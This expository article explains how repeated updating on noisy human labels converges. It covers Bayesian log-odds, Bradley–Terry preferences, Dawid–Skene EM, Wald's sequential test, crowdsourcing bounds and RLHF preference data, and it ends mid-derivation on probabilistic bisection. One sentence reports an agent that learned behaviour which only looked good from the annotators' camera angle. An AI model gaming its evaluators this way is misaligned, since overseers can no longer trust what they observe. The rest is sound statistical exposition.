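# Learning from noisy or fallible human feedback: when repeated updating converges

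## What is updated, how annotators err, and what convergence means

In learning from human feedback, people's judgements determine a system's beliefs or behaviour, in place of known correct answers. These people are called annotators, and each judgement is a label, which is either a yes or no or a statement that A is better than B. Because annotators make mistakes, the system collects more labels and updates again. Whether repeated updating ends at the truth depends on how often annotators err, and even more on what kind of errors they make.

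Take a chatbot that has answered "Canberra" to the question of what Australia's capital is. A checking system has no way of knowing whether that is right, so it asks several people, one after another, and revises its confidence after each reply. Bayes' rule fixes the size of each revision. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

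odds after a "yes" = odds before × P(yes | correct) / P(yes | wrong)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds after a "yes" are the old log-odds plus ln[P(yes | correct) / P(yes | wrong)].

Suppose the system starts at even odds, a log-odds of zero, and each annotator is right 70% of the time whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". One "yes" adds ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, to the log-odds and raises the posterior (the probability the system assigns to "yes" after the labels so far) to 70%. A second "yes" brings the log-odds to 1.69 and the posterior to 84%. If the third annotator replies "no", the system subtracts 0.85 and the posterior returns to 70%. The posterior depends only on the difference between the number of "yes" and "no" replies, not their order. Seven "yes" replies and three "no" replies differ by four, which gives a posterior of about 97%.

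If "Canberra" is correct, each label raises the log-odds by 0.85 with probability 0.7 and lowers them by 0.85 with probability 0.3, for an average gain of 0.34. The procedure works because this average is positive. After twenty labels, the log-odds are 6.8 on average, which corresponds to odds of nearly 900 to 1.

The same rule weights annotators by skill. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves that an independent annotator with accuracy a should get weight ln(a/(1−a)). Someone who is right 30% of the time is therefore as useful as someone who is right 70% of the time, because the system can reverse the vote. Only an annotator with an accuracy of exactly 50% provides no information. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) proves that no other way of combining the votes does better when the system knows everyone's error rate, even if some people skip some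 questions. Annotators can also err more in one direction than the other. If someone approves 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, their "yes" adds 0.59 to the log-odds that an answer is correct, and their "no" subtracts 1.61. An annotator's confusion matrix is the table of these rates, with one row for each true class.

The resulting posterior is also calibrated, meaning that 84% of the items assigned a probability of 84% are correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) proves this for the Bayesian vote, whether the annotators are people or language models. But the calculation requires the right error rates and labels that are independent given the truth. If the rates are somewhat wrong, the posterior can be badly overconfident but still move in the right direction. For example, a system that assumes 90% accuracy for annotators who are right 70% of the time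 will report 99% after two yeses, when it should report 84%. Labels that are not independent can cause much worse errors.

### What gets updated

In the Canberra case the system updates a belief about one item. Often it has to update a ranking instead, or a set of scores behind a ranking, and people supply comparisons. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the prevalent approach:

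P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of A and B, and the log-odds of choosing A are the gap s_A − s_B. A gap of 0.85 gives the 70% of the earlier example, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 52%. So this model has no single flip rate (the probability that a two-way label is the opposite of the correct one). Mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so their frequency is evidence about its size. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a noisy annotator can therefore be more informative than a perfectly consistent one, whose replies reveal the order of two items but not the distance between them.

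People don't always choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cyclic preferences among the violations. For example, someone may prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is friendlier. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Annotators may also want different things, and then one shared set of scores describes none of them well.

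The system may also update a policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. In the loop Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the system picks pairs of outputs, annotators compare them, and the comparisons are used to train a reward model, which scores outputs. The system then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, and the policy produces new outputs for the next comparisons. An annotator's mistake reaches the policy only through the reward model. But the policy also changes what annotators see next, which doesn't happen in the Canberra case.

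### How annotators err

An annotator who knows a country's capital may still click the wrong button, though she would most likely click the right one if asked again. Errors like this are independent from one answer to the next, so taking a majority vote over many answers reduces them. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of eleven is right about 92% of the time.

A persistent error recurs whenever the same question is asked. A man who believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney will reject "Canberra" every time, so a system that treats his ten replies as ten independent labels overestimates how much evidence it has. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, call this the natural model when all the replies come from a single human. They also show that if two rankings differ in only one comparison, and the annotator gets any given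 comparison wrong with probability p, no method can tell the two rankings apart with probability greater than 1 − p. In general, the system therefore cannot recover the exact ranking, however many times it asks. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) reports that errors often stay the same when a question is repeated and in some cases increase.

The effect of repetition depends on what the system repeats. Ten people who formed their opinions separately can supply ten independent labels, even if none of them would ever change their answer. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) applies this idea in reverse, representing independent noise as many copies of a test, each with its own fixed outcome. Similarly, a model that learns from many different pairs can average out errors that are fixed on each pair, as long as they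 are unrelated between pairs. But a recommender system usually serves one person at a time, as *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* (2018) observes, and has no crowd to ask.

Real people seem to make both kinds of error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants return after three days and compare the same pairs of chatbot responses, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. If each person had a fixed true preference and all the errors were independent, 68% agreement would mean that people chose against their true preference about 20% of the time. This estimate is rough because the sample is very small and some participants may have changed their minds. A retest also cannot detect persistent error, because someone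 who makes the same mistake both times still gives matching answers.

Now suppose that 70% of the available annotators believe the answer is Sydney. This is systematic bias, an error in a consistent direction that annotators share. The system still treats each annotator as 70% accurate, so each label now lowers the log-odds of "Canberra" by 0.34 on average, where before it raised them by the same amount. After twenty labels, its odds are typically nearly 900 to 1 against "Canberra". Adding annotators from the same population doesn't help, because their labels on average strengthen the error.

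Less contrived biases are easy to find. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people judging a language model's text favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, since accuracy is hard to check without outside help. The damage can also be out of proportion to the error rate. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates the effect of 3.5% wrong labels on a model that picks one of several options for a message. Random errors lower accuracy by about 0.1 points, while errors that replace an option with the similar one it is usually mistaken for lower it by about 1.3. Language models supplied those labels. Both figures are interpolated from noisier runs, so the gap between them matters more than their exact values.

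A system could in principle reverse a biased vote, as Li's weights do. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of Bradley–Terry that gives each annotator a separate probability of reporting the opposite of what the scores imply. However, to detect that an annotator is reversing, the system must compare their replies with known answers or with replies from enough other annotators who do not share the fault.

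Finally, the error can depend on what the system shows the annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an agent that learned a behaviour that looked good only from the annotators' camera angle. With a second camera, the same people might well have given the right labels. In a milder case, a film recommender offers two films so alike that the viewer cannot choose between them. The viewer's skill has not changed, but the label is now close to a coin flip. This is awkward for any system that selects the comparisons where its predictions are least certain, because under Bradley–Terry people err most on close pairs.

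What the system shows annotators can also influence their replies. If an annotator reads the system's verdict and repeats it, the log-odds rule counts the repetition as new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates this with three rounds in which simulated humans relay the system's reports and nothing new is learned. The number of relays depends on the system's confidence. The paper measures how far the log-odds drift from the exact Bayesian value.

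These kinds of error overlap. A shared false belief is both systematic and persistent, and the bad camera angle biases everyone who views the footage. The practical test is whether another label from the source the system would use has an independent chance of being right.

### What counts as convergence

Updating converges when further labels stop moving the result by any appreciable amount. Where it stops is a separate matter.

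It may settle on the truth: the posterior of the correct hypothesis approaches 1, or the scores approach the right ones. Independent annotators who are better than chance bring this about in the Canberra case. (Nobody collects labels forever, so a working system also needs a stopping rule, a point at which it quits asking.)

It may settle on a falsehood, as with the Sydney majority. That can happen even if nobody gives a false reply. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies a firm that learns about demand from its own sales and considers two models of its customers. Both are misspecified, meaning that neither describes how the sales really arise. A high price is best under one model and a low price under the other, and the firm sees only what sells at the price it sets. If the sales at each price seem to confirm the model that favors that price,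 the firm locks into one price forever, possibly the wrong one. Which price it locks into depends partly on chance.

The same firm may instead never settle. Dai and colleagues prove that it keeps swinging between the two models, even with unlimited data, if the sales at each price count against the model that recommended that price. Overreaction may also keep beliefs from settling. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) includes an example of a learner whose beliefs move roughly twice as far after each signal as Bayes' rule prescribes and show no sign of settling.

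The target can also change. People's tastes shift, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences while answering the questions. A system that follows a changing target has to give old labels less weight, so it never has enough current ones to average out the noise, and its error levels off above zero. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) analyses a learner who chooses when to gather information about a changing state. In the long run, this learner either stops gathering information or cycles between two levels of confidence.

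All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer. "What is the capital of Australia?" has one, Canberra, but it is much less clear that "which summary is better?" does. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the researchers on one summarisation project agreed with each other in only about 73% of cases. In such cases, "correct" can only mean agreement with a chosen standard, such as the researchers' own verdict or the annotators' average preference, and a system can converge on one of these without matching the other.

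### Labels and rounds

Convergence time can be measured in labels or in rounds. A round is one cycle of asking and updating. Under the exact definition in *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018), a procedure takes r rounds if its questions divide into r successive batches, and the questions in each batch depend only on the replies to earlier batches. A batch may contain one label or many thousands.

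Each label takes annotators' time, and each round adds a wait. *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons* (Braverman, Mao and Weinberg, 2016) gives the example of students grading one another's work, where a round might take a week and the grades are due within a few weeks.

Using more rounds can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, because early replies show which later questions are worth asking. Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019), in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, study how to find the best k of n items, in order, by comparing pairs. With error-free comparisons, one round requires on the order of n² comparisons, while two rounds require on the order of n√k + n^(4/3). Ignoring constant factors, finding the best ten of a thousand items takes roughly a million comparisons in one round and 13,000 in two. If each comparison is right only two times in three, both numbers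 are multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of k.

When a policy is being updated, each new round can also change which outputs annotators see. Those outputs are fixed within a round, so extra labels reduce independent error but not error that annotators share, such as that caused by a misleading camera angle. The policy can show new outputs only in the next round, when it may correct an earlier mistake or begin to reinforce it.

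### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers unlimited labels and every case that meets its assumptions, but it guarantees nothing when those assumptions fail. For instance, *Beyond Labels* (2026) bounds the number of questions a classifier needs by assuming that every human reply carries at least some fixed amount of information. Replies about two nearly identical films may carry less than that amount.

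In a simulation, the experimenter knows the truth and can measure the error exactly, but the simulated annotators make only the mistakes they were programmed to make. Each run also stops after a finite number of updates. *LADDER* (2026), for example, reports estimates over 50 turns of noisy feedback and states that its curves do not establish convergence with unlimited data.

Experiments with people capture mistakes that nobody thought to program into a simulation. But they tend to be small and short, and when they ask about preferences, there may be no correct answers to score annotators against. Deployment records are larger and cover longer periods, and they include how annotators and the system react to each other. However, they rarely come with a comparison group, so a ranking that has stopped changing may be correct or may only have stopped receiving labels that could change it.

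## Proofs about one question answered many times

In the Canberra example, each label moves the log-odds up or down by 0.85, so they follow a random walk. If the annotators err independently, the walk drifts towards the truth. The important quantity is how fast it drifts relative to how widely it scatters.

### Why the walk ends at the truth

The drift is the average step. For annotators with accuracy a, it is

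D(a‖1−a) = a ln[a/(1−a)] + (1−a) ln[(1−a)/a]

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence of P from Q is the sum, over every outcome x, of P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]. Here P gives the probabilities of a "yes" and a "no" if the answer is correct, and Q gives them if it is wrong. The divergence is 0.34 at 70% accuracy and 0.02 at 55%.

The divergence is never negative. Its negative is the sum of P(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]. Since ln t is at most t − 1, this is at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical, which for these annotators means an accuracy of exactly one half.

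So any known accuracy other than one half gives a positive drift, and by the law of large numbers the log-odds of the truth grow without limit. Their standard deviation also grows, but more slowly. At 70% accuracy, the log-odds after twenty labels average 6.8 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a wrong verdict is still quite possible. After eighty labels, the average is 27 and the standard deviation is 6.9.

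When annotators' error rates differ between correct and wrong answers, the log-odds drift at different speeds. Annotators who approve 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones raise the log-odds of a correct answer by an average of 0.37 per judgment and lower those of a wrong answer by 0.51, so the system identifies wrong answers sooner.

How quickly does the chance of a wrong verdict fall? Consider the square root of the odds against the truth. A right label multiplies it by √((1−a)/a) and a wrong label by √(a/(1−a)), so on average each label multiplies it by

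a√((1−a)/a) + (1−a)√(a/(1−a)) = 2√(a(1−a))

Because the labels are independent, the average after n labels is this factor to the power n. A majority vote can go wrong only if the odds against the truth are at least 1, and the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average. The error of a majority vote is therefore at most [2√(a(1−a))]ⁿ, which is 0.917ⁿ at 70% accuracy and 0.995ⁿ at 55%. The bound is crude for small n. After eleven labels at 70% accuracy, it allows an error of 38%, but the true error is 8%. Still, it has the right exponential rate, and it shows how many more labels are needed when annotators are weak.

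### When to stop asking

A system that fixes the number of labels in advance wastes some of them. If the first eight annotators all say "yes", a ninth reply will hardly matter. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, in which the system collects labels only until the log-odds reach an upper or lower threshold.

Suppose the system may be wrong on at most 1% of items, which requires odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.6. At 70% accuracy each label shifts the log-odds by 0.85, so one answer must lead the other by 5.4 labels. Leads are whole numbers, so the test stops at six, where the error rate is 0.6%; stopping at five would leave it at 1.4%. The correct answer nearly always finishes six labels ahead and occasionally six behind, so its average final lead is 5.93. Each label adds an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to that lead, so the test takes an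 average of 5.93/0.4, or about 15 labels.

At 55% accuracy, a label shifts the log-odds by only 0.20, so the required lead rises to 23. Each label adds 0.1 to the lead on average, so the test takes about 225 labels.

For comparison, the table gives the smallest fixed number of labels whose majority vote is wrong at most 1% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the error is 1.2% with 29 labels and just under 1% with 31.

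| Accuracy of each annotator | Lead at which to stop | Average labels with Wald's test | Labels in a fixed majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 15 | 31 |
| 55% | 23 | 225 | about 540 |

Stopping early cuts the average number of labels by about half here, and the reduction approaches a factor of four as the error targets get stricter. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other rule with error rates as low needs fewer labels on average. But at 70% accuracy, about one item in twenty needs more labels than the fixed vote of 31.

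All of this depends on knowing the annotators' accuracy. If the system assumes 70% and they are right 55% of the time, stopping at a lead of six gives the wrong answer on 23% of items, while the system reports an error rate of 0.6%. More labels of the same quality would eventually correct these errors, but the system stops collecting labels once the lead reaches six.

### When nobody knows how good the annotators are

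In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate the true answers and each annotator's accuracy together, when neither is known. Measuring accuracy by counting mistakes requires the true answers, while working out the answers by weighting the votes requires the accuracies. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) describes their setting as a set of patients whom several clinicians had each classified.

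The model gives every annotator a confusion matrix and assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed. With three classes, each matrix has six free entries. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that a model this flexible often overfits small datasets. The one-coin model, a simpler version for yes-or-no questions, gives each annotator a single accuracy.

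Here is that version at work on six questions and five invented annotators. Y stands for "yes" and N for "no".

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Accuracy, pass 1 | Accuracy, pass 2 | Accuracy, pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | 83% | 93% | 99% |
| Ben | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | 83% | 93% | 99% |
| Cleo | Y | N | N | Y | N | N | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Dan | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | 67% | 53% | 50% |
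| Eva | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Majority | Y | N | Y | N | N | N | | | |

The method is called expectation-maximization, or EM, and it alternates between two steps.

1. Start by treating the majority answers as true. Ada and Ben match five of the six, so their estimated accuracy is 83%. The others match four, or 67%.
2. Use those accuracies to compute a posterior for every question by Bayes' rule (the "expectation" step). Ada's and Ben's votes each multiply the odds by 5 and the others' by 2. On Q6, the odds of "yes" are 5 × 5 against 2 × 2 × 2, or 25 to 8, and the posterior of "yes" is 76%. Two votes have overturned three.
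3. Re-estimate each accuracy as the average posterior of the answers that person gave (the "maximization" step). Ada and Ben rise to 93% and everyone else falls to about 55%.
4. Repeat. The posterior of "yes" on Q6 climbs to 99%, and the accuracies head for 100% for Ada and Ben and 50% for the rest.

Each pass raises the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the table of answers, or leaves it unchanged, so the loop settles. But it may settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, even though a quite different solution has a higher likelihood.

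If the loop starts on the same table with the belief that Cleo is infallible, it treats her answers as certainly true, scores her at 100% against them, and converges after one pass. The resulting solution makes the observed table about 32 times less likely than the one in which Ada and Ben are right, but the loop can't correct it because an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% can never move again. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, avoid this by keeping every estimated accuracy a small distance from 0% and 100%.

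Dawid and Skene admitted that they did not know how accurate their estimate was, as *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) recalls, and proofs took more than three decades to arrive. Gao and Zhou prove that if the loop starts well, the share of wrong answers is at most about

exp(−½ n · max[ν, D(μ‖1−μ)])

where n is the number of annotators, all of whom label every item. The accuracies in this formula count anyone below one half as if the system had reversed their answers: μ is the average accuracy, and ν is the average of (2 × accuracy − 1)². If everyone is equally good, the larger term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that drives the random walk. So not knowing the accuracies costs a constant factor in the exponent, and the error still falls exponentially.

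The conditions are demanding, because there must be more than n² items and Gao and Zhou's starting step works only if one answer is noticeably more common than the other. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) take the starting point from a spectral method and prove that running EM from there gives the best possible convergence rate up to a logarithmic factor.

The guarantee in Gao and Zhou's theorem already holds after the first pass. Further passes may remove a few errors, but they do not improve the guarantee's exponent. The accuracy comes from starting near the truth, and the loop's convergence is not evidence that it started there.

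### The mirror image

Another solution fits the observed labels exactly as well as the best-fitting one. In it, all six answers in the table are reversed, Ada and Ben are always wrong, and the other three still guess. No number of further labels from the same people can distinguish the two solutions. Karger and colleagues note that, in general, correct answers with accuracies p produce the same data as reversed answers with accuracies 1 − p.

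Breaking the tie requires information from outside the table. The usual assumption is that annotators are right more often than wrong on average. Gao and Zhou apply this assumption at the end, reversing every answer if the estimated accuracies average less than one half. In the example, the averages are 70% and 30%, so the rule keeps the original. A few questions with known answers can also break the tie. The astronomy project Space Warps mixed images with known answers into its volunteers' work.

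Karger and colleagues defend the assumption another way, by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. The assumption then holds automatically. This seems reasonable for their example of deciding which images are suitable for children, but by this definition Sydney would be the capital of Australia if most of the crowd thought so.

Even with the tie-breaking rule, the loop still assumes that annotators answer independently. Ada and Ben gave identical answers to all six questions, so the loop rated both as excellent. If Ben had copied Ada, the loop would have reached the same accuracies, because the table would be the same. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, call the independence assumption quite restrictive in practice and model the correlations between experts explicitly. Errors that most annotators share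 are worse, because the loop then gives the most weight to the people who share them.

### Where weighting beats the majority, and where it loses

Is the loop worth the trouble, given how simple a majority vote is? Gao and Zhou have an example on each side.

In the first, a few annotators are always right and everyone else flips a coin. A majority vote is reliable only if the number of experts is well above the square root of the total number of annotators. With 100 experts among 10,000 annotators, it gets about 16% of items wrong, because the gap between the coin-flippers' right and wrong votes is typically about 100, which can be enough to outweigh the experts. With far fewer experts, it does little better than a coin. The weighted method identifies the experts by their agreement with one another, and its error falls exponentially as the number of experts grows.

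The second example has two types of question. Half the annotators are right 80% of the time on common questions and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. The one-coin model can't represent this difference because it gives each person a single accuracy. It estimates that accuracy mostly from the common questions, so it treats the specialists in rare questions as guessers and gives their answers no weight, even on the rare questions, where only they do better than chance. With probability at least 0.3, the number of mistakes is at least an eighth of the number of rare questions, even with many annotators. Majority vote weights everyone equally, and its error falls exponentially as annotators are added.

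So a majority vote needs a crowd that is better than chance on each kind of item, while the weighted vote also needs each person's skill to carry over from one kind to another. Gao and Zhou note that one could also estimate each annotator's type, but leave open whether such a method would have a guarantee.

### How many labels each item needs

In a large labelling project, nobody answers every question. Karger and colleagues study a market like Amazon Mechanical Turk, where each item goes to ℓ annotators, each annotator takes a batch of r items, and the system assigns items to batches at random. Their measure of the crowd's quality is

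q = average of (2 × accuracy − 1)²

If everyone is 70% accurate, q is 0.16; at 55% it is 0.01. If a tenth of the crowd is always right and the rest guess, q is 0.1.

Their main result is that reducing the average error to ε takes a number of labels per item proportional to (1/q) ln(1/ε). Their algorithm achieves this, and no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor on the hardest crowds with a given q. Wald's test also depends on the squared edge over guessing, because the drift of the random walk is about 2(2a − 1)² when the accuracy a is near one half. Halving the annotators' edge therefore quadruples the number of labels needed.

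The proof assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on every item, so all items are equally hard. It also assumes that annotators' accuracies are drawn independently from the same population, with an average above one half, and that the number of items is large compared with the batches.

The algorithm resembles EM but uses plain sums. It scores each item by adding up the answers, weighted by the annotators' current reliability, then scores each annotator by how well their answers agree with the item scores. When it compares an annotator's answer with an item's score, it leaves that answer out of the score, so annotators get no credit for agreeing with themselves. The procedure in effect computes the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the answers, so, unlike EM, it reaches the same result from almost any random start.

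There is a threshold below which this stops working:

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1

Above this threshold, comparing annotators with one another reveals who is reliable. Below it, there is too little overlap to tell, and Karger and colleagues observed in simulations that the error grows with each pass. In that case they advise stopping after one pass, which is essentially a majority vote. They saw similar behaviour with EM.

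For a crowd with q = 0.16, the system is above the threshold with eight annotators per item and eight items per annotator, or with three annotators per item and 21 items per annotator. For q = 0.01, it needs just over a hundred annotators per item and just over a hundred items per annotator. Giving each annotator more items is the cheap way to cross the threshold because it doesn't raise the cost per label, although people get tired as they label more items.

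The theorem describes how the number of labels needed grows, but its constants are too loose for planning. *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, by Karger, Oh and Shah, gives an explicit bound. When r is at least ℓ and there are very many items, the error is at most exp(−(ℓq − 1)/8). If all annotators are 70% accurate, this bound guarantees an error of 1% only with 237 labels per item, while an ordinary majority vote achieves it with 31. Majority vote is already the best rule when all annotators are equally accurate, because there are no better ones to find. The algorithm helps when their accuracy varies. If one annotator in ten is always right and the others guess, the number of labels needed is proportional to 100 for a majority vote and to 10 for the algorithm.

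Karger and colleagues also prove that choosing each new batch in the light of earlier answers can reduce the number of answers needed by at most a constant factor. This is consistent with Wald's result, since his test saves a factor between two and four. Karger's result also assumes that annotators cannot be called back. If a system can recognise good annotators and bring them back, adaptive assignment may save much more.

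Their method works even when q is unknown. It starts with an estimate of q = 1/2, collects two separate sets of labels and compares the resulting answers. If the answers disagree on more than a small share of items, it halves the estimate, collects more labels and tries again. This raises the total number of labels by only a constant factor. Agreement is an unreliable stopping rule when errors are not independent, because two crowds with the same false belief will agree at once.

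A similar result holds for numerical answers, such as estimates of an object's position in an image. *Iterative Bayesian Learning for Crowdsourced Regression* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with many items and enough answers from each person, its estimate becomes nearly as accurate as one made with knowledge of everyone's noise level. The benefit over plain averaging can be large. Suppose one annotator's answers have a variance of 1 and four others' have a variance of 16. The plain average of the five has a variance of 2.6, and the properly weighted average has a variance of 0.8.

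### Labelling many items once

Collecting repeated labels is a poor use of annotation if the aim is to train a model, not to answer any particular question. With annotators who are 70% accurate, 3,000 labels can cover either 3,000 items with 70% of them right, or 600 items with five labels each and 84% right. The model may well learn more from the larger set, even though a higher share of its labels are wrong.

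However, the Dawid–Skene loop is useless when each item has only one label. The majority answer is then whatever the single annotator said, so everyone agrees with the majority and EM estimates that all annotators are perfect. In *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) instead check annotators against the model being trained. They train it on the raw labels, then compare its predictions with each annotator's labels to estimate a confusion matrix for each person. Someone who labels at random will disagree with the model far more often than someone careful. They then retrain the model with more weight on the labels that now look credible.

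"Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data" proves that labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly if annotator quality exceeds a threshold. The argument assumes that unlabelled items cost little or nothing and that each annotator labels enough items for their quality to be estimated. It also assumes that the model can represent the true rule and doesn't memorise the annotators' mistakes. A model that had memorised its training labels would agree with every annotator, so it couldn't be used to tell good annotators from bad ones.

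Khetan and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated labels help when annotators fall below a quality threshold. They also report that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, which is too few for EM to improve much on a majority vote.

Some developers of language models have also relied on many fallible annotators, but without a method for estimating their reliability. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers say they did not filter annotators by agreement, though they banned a few who did very poor work. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

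### The same methods on preference data

Comparisons between chatbot responses are a natural test for these methods because annotators disagree so much. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, run a Dawid–Skene loop on two public datasets. Each annotator has a three-by-three confusion matrix whose categories are preferring one response, preferring the other, and calling a tie. The reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal, so an annotator whose answers are unrelated to the truth would score one third.

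On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, the average score is 0.65. Some annotators score below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to people who labelled too few comparisons for their estimates to become stable. A low score may therefore belong to a bad annotator or simply to a new one, which is the batch-size problem again. The loop also declares ties in 29% of comparisons, against 12% for simple vote-counting, and training excludes the tied comparisons.

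The resulting models do somewhat better, though not in every case. Huang and colleagues start from direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. One Llama model trained this way beats a version of GPT-4 on 43.7% of prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark. Cleaning the labels and giving contested ones less weight raises this to 46.6%. For a Qwen model trained on the same data, the same changes lower the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. Benchmarks test the trained model, so they give only indirect evidence about whether the reliability scores are right.

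The other dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues use each rating's position in the record as a stand-in for a person. They find consistent differences between positions, but a position's score may blend several people's habits, so it is unclear whose reliability it measures.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate the attentiveness of ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two responses and click on one. No two users see the same pair, so there is no table of shared questions. Instead, the two responses come from two different models, one of which is better overall. If an ideal judge would prefer the better model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

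1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A user who clicks at random has η = 0 and picks each model half the time.

As with the mirror image, different parameter values can fit the data equally well in this setup. If μ is 0.6 and the user is fully attentive, they pick the better model 60% of the time. They also pick it 60% of the time if μ is 1 and their attentiveness is only 0.2, so the two cases can't be distinguished however many clicks are collected. Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for all users. They prove that the EM estimate of how attentiveness varies across the population then converges to the truth as the numbers of users and clicks grow. Under that assumption the likelihood has only one maximum, so convergence of the algorithm implies convergence to the truth, which is unusual.

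Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of expert judgements. With forty judgements, the standard error is about eight percentage points, nearly as large as the ten-point gap between 0.6 and chance. Judging a single user also takes a lot of data. When μ is 0.6, Wald's test needs about 225 clicks to distinguish a fully attentive user from a random clicker at a 1% error rate, the same number of answers needed to settle one question with annotators who are 55% accurate.

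Every method in this family also assumes that each comparison has a true answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this holds only to varying degrees, since some people have no preference between two responses until they are asked for one. Huang and colleagues treat their "true preference" as a statistical summary and do not claim it is the one correct answer. On that reading, an annotator may get a low reliability score because they were careless or because their tastes differ from those of the annotators who agree with one another.

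## Proofs about searching and sorting with wrong answers

Wald's test is a rule for when to stop repeating a single question. A system that is placing an item on a scale can also choose which question to ask next. Suppose annotators have ranked seven essays from worst to best, and the system has to place a new one. There are eight possible places, from place 1 below all seven essays to place 8 above them all. The system can pick any of the seven and ask whether the new essay is better than that one.

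If every reply were correct, the system could use binary search. It would compare the new essay with the middle one, discard half the places and repeat, and three comparisons would be enough. But a single wrong reply permanently discards the right place, and at a flip rate of 20% all three replies are right only about half the time.

### Probabilistic bisection

In 1963 Michael Horstein, who was studying how to send messages over a noisy line, proposed a search that never discards anything. It works as follows:

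1. Give every place a probability.
2. Ask the question that splits the total probability most nearly in half, in other words at the median of the posterior.
3. Multiply the probability of each place that agrees with the reply by 1 − p, and that of every other place by p, where p is the flip rate. Rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Go back to step 2.

In this example the flip rate is 20%, errors are independent, and the new essay belongs in place 6.

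| Reply | Places 1–4, each | Place 5 | Place 6 | Places 7–8, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Better than essay 4 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Worse than essay 6 | 7% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Worse than essay 5 (wrong) | 11% | 42% | 11% | 3% |

After the first reply, no comparison splits the probability exactly in half. Essays 5 and 6 both give a 40–60 split, and the system happens to pick essay 6. The third reply is wrong and makes place 5 the most likely. Binary search would have made the same three comparisons and stopped at that wrong answer. Probabilistic bisection compares the new essay with essay 4 again, then with essay 5 again. If both replies are correct, places 5 and 6 each have a probability of 36%, and the search continues.

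### How many questions a search needs

When a question splits the posterior exactly in half, a right reply multiplies the probability of the true place by 2(1 − p), and a wrong one multiplies it by 2p. The average gain in the base-2 logarithm of that probability is therefore

(1−p) log₂[2(1−p)] + p log₂[2p] = 1 − H(p)

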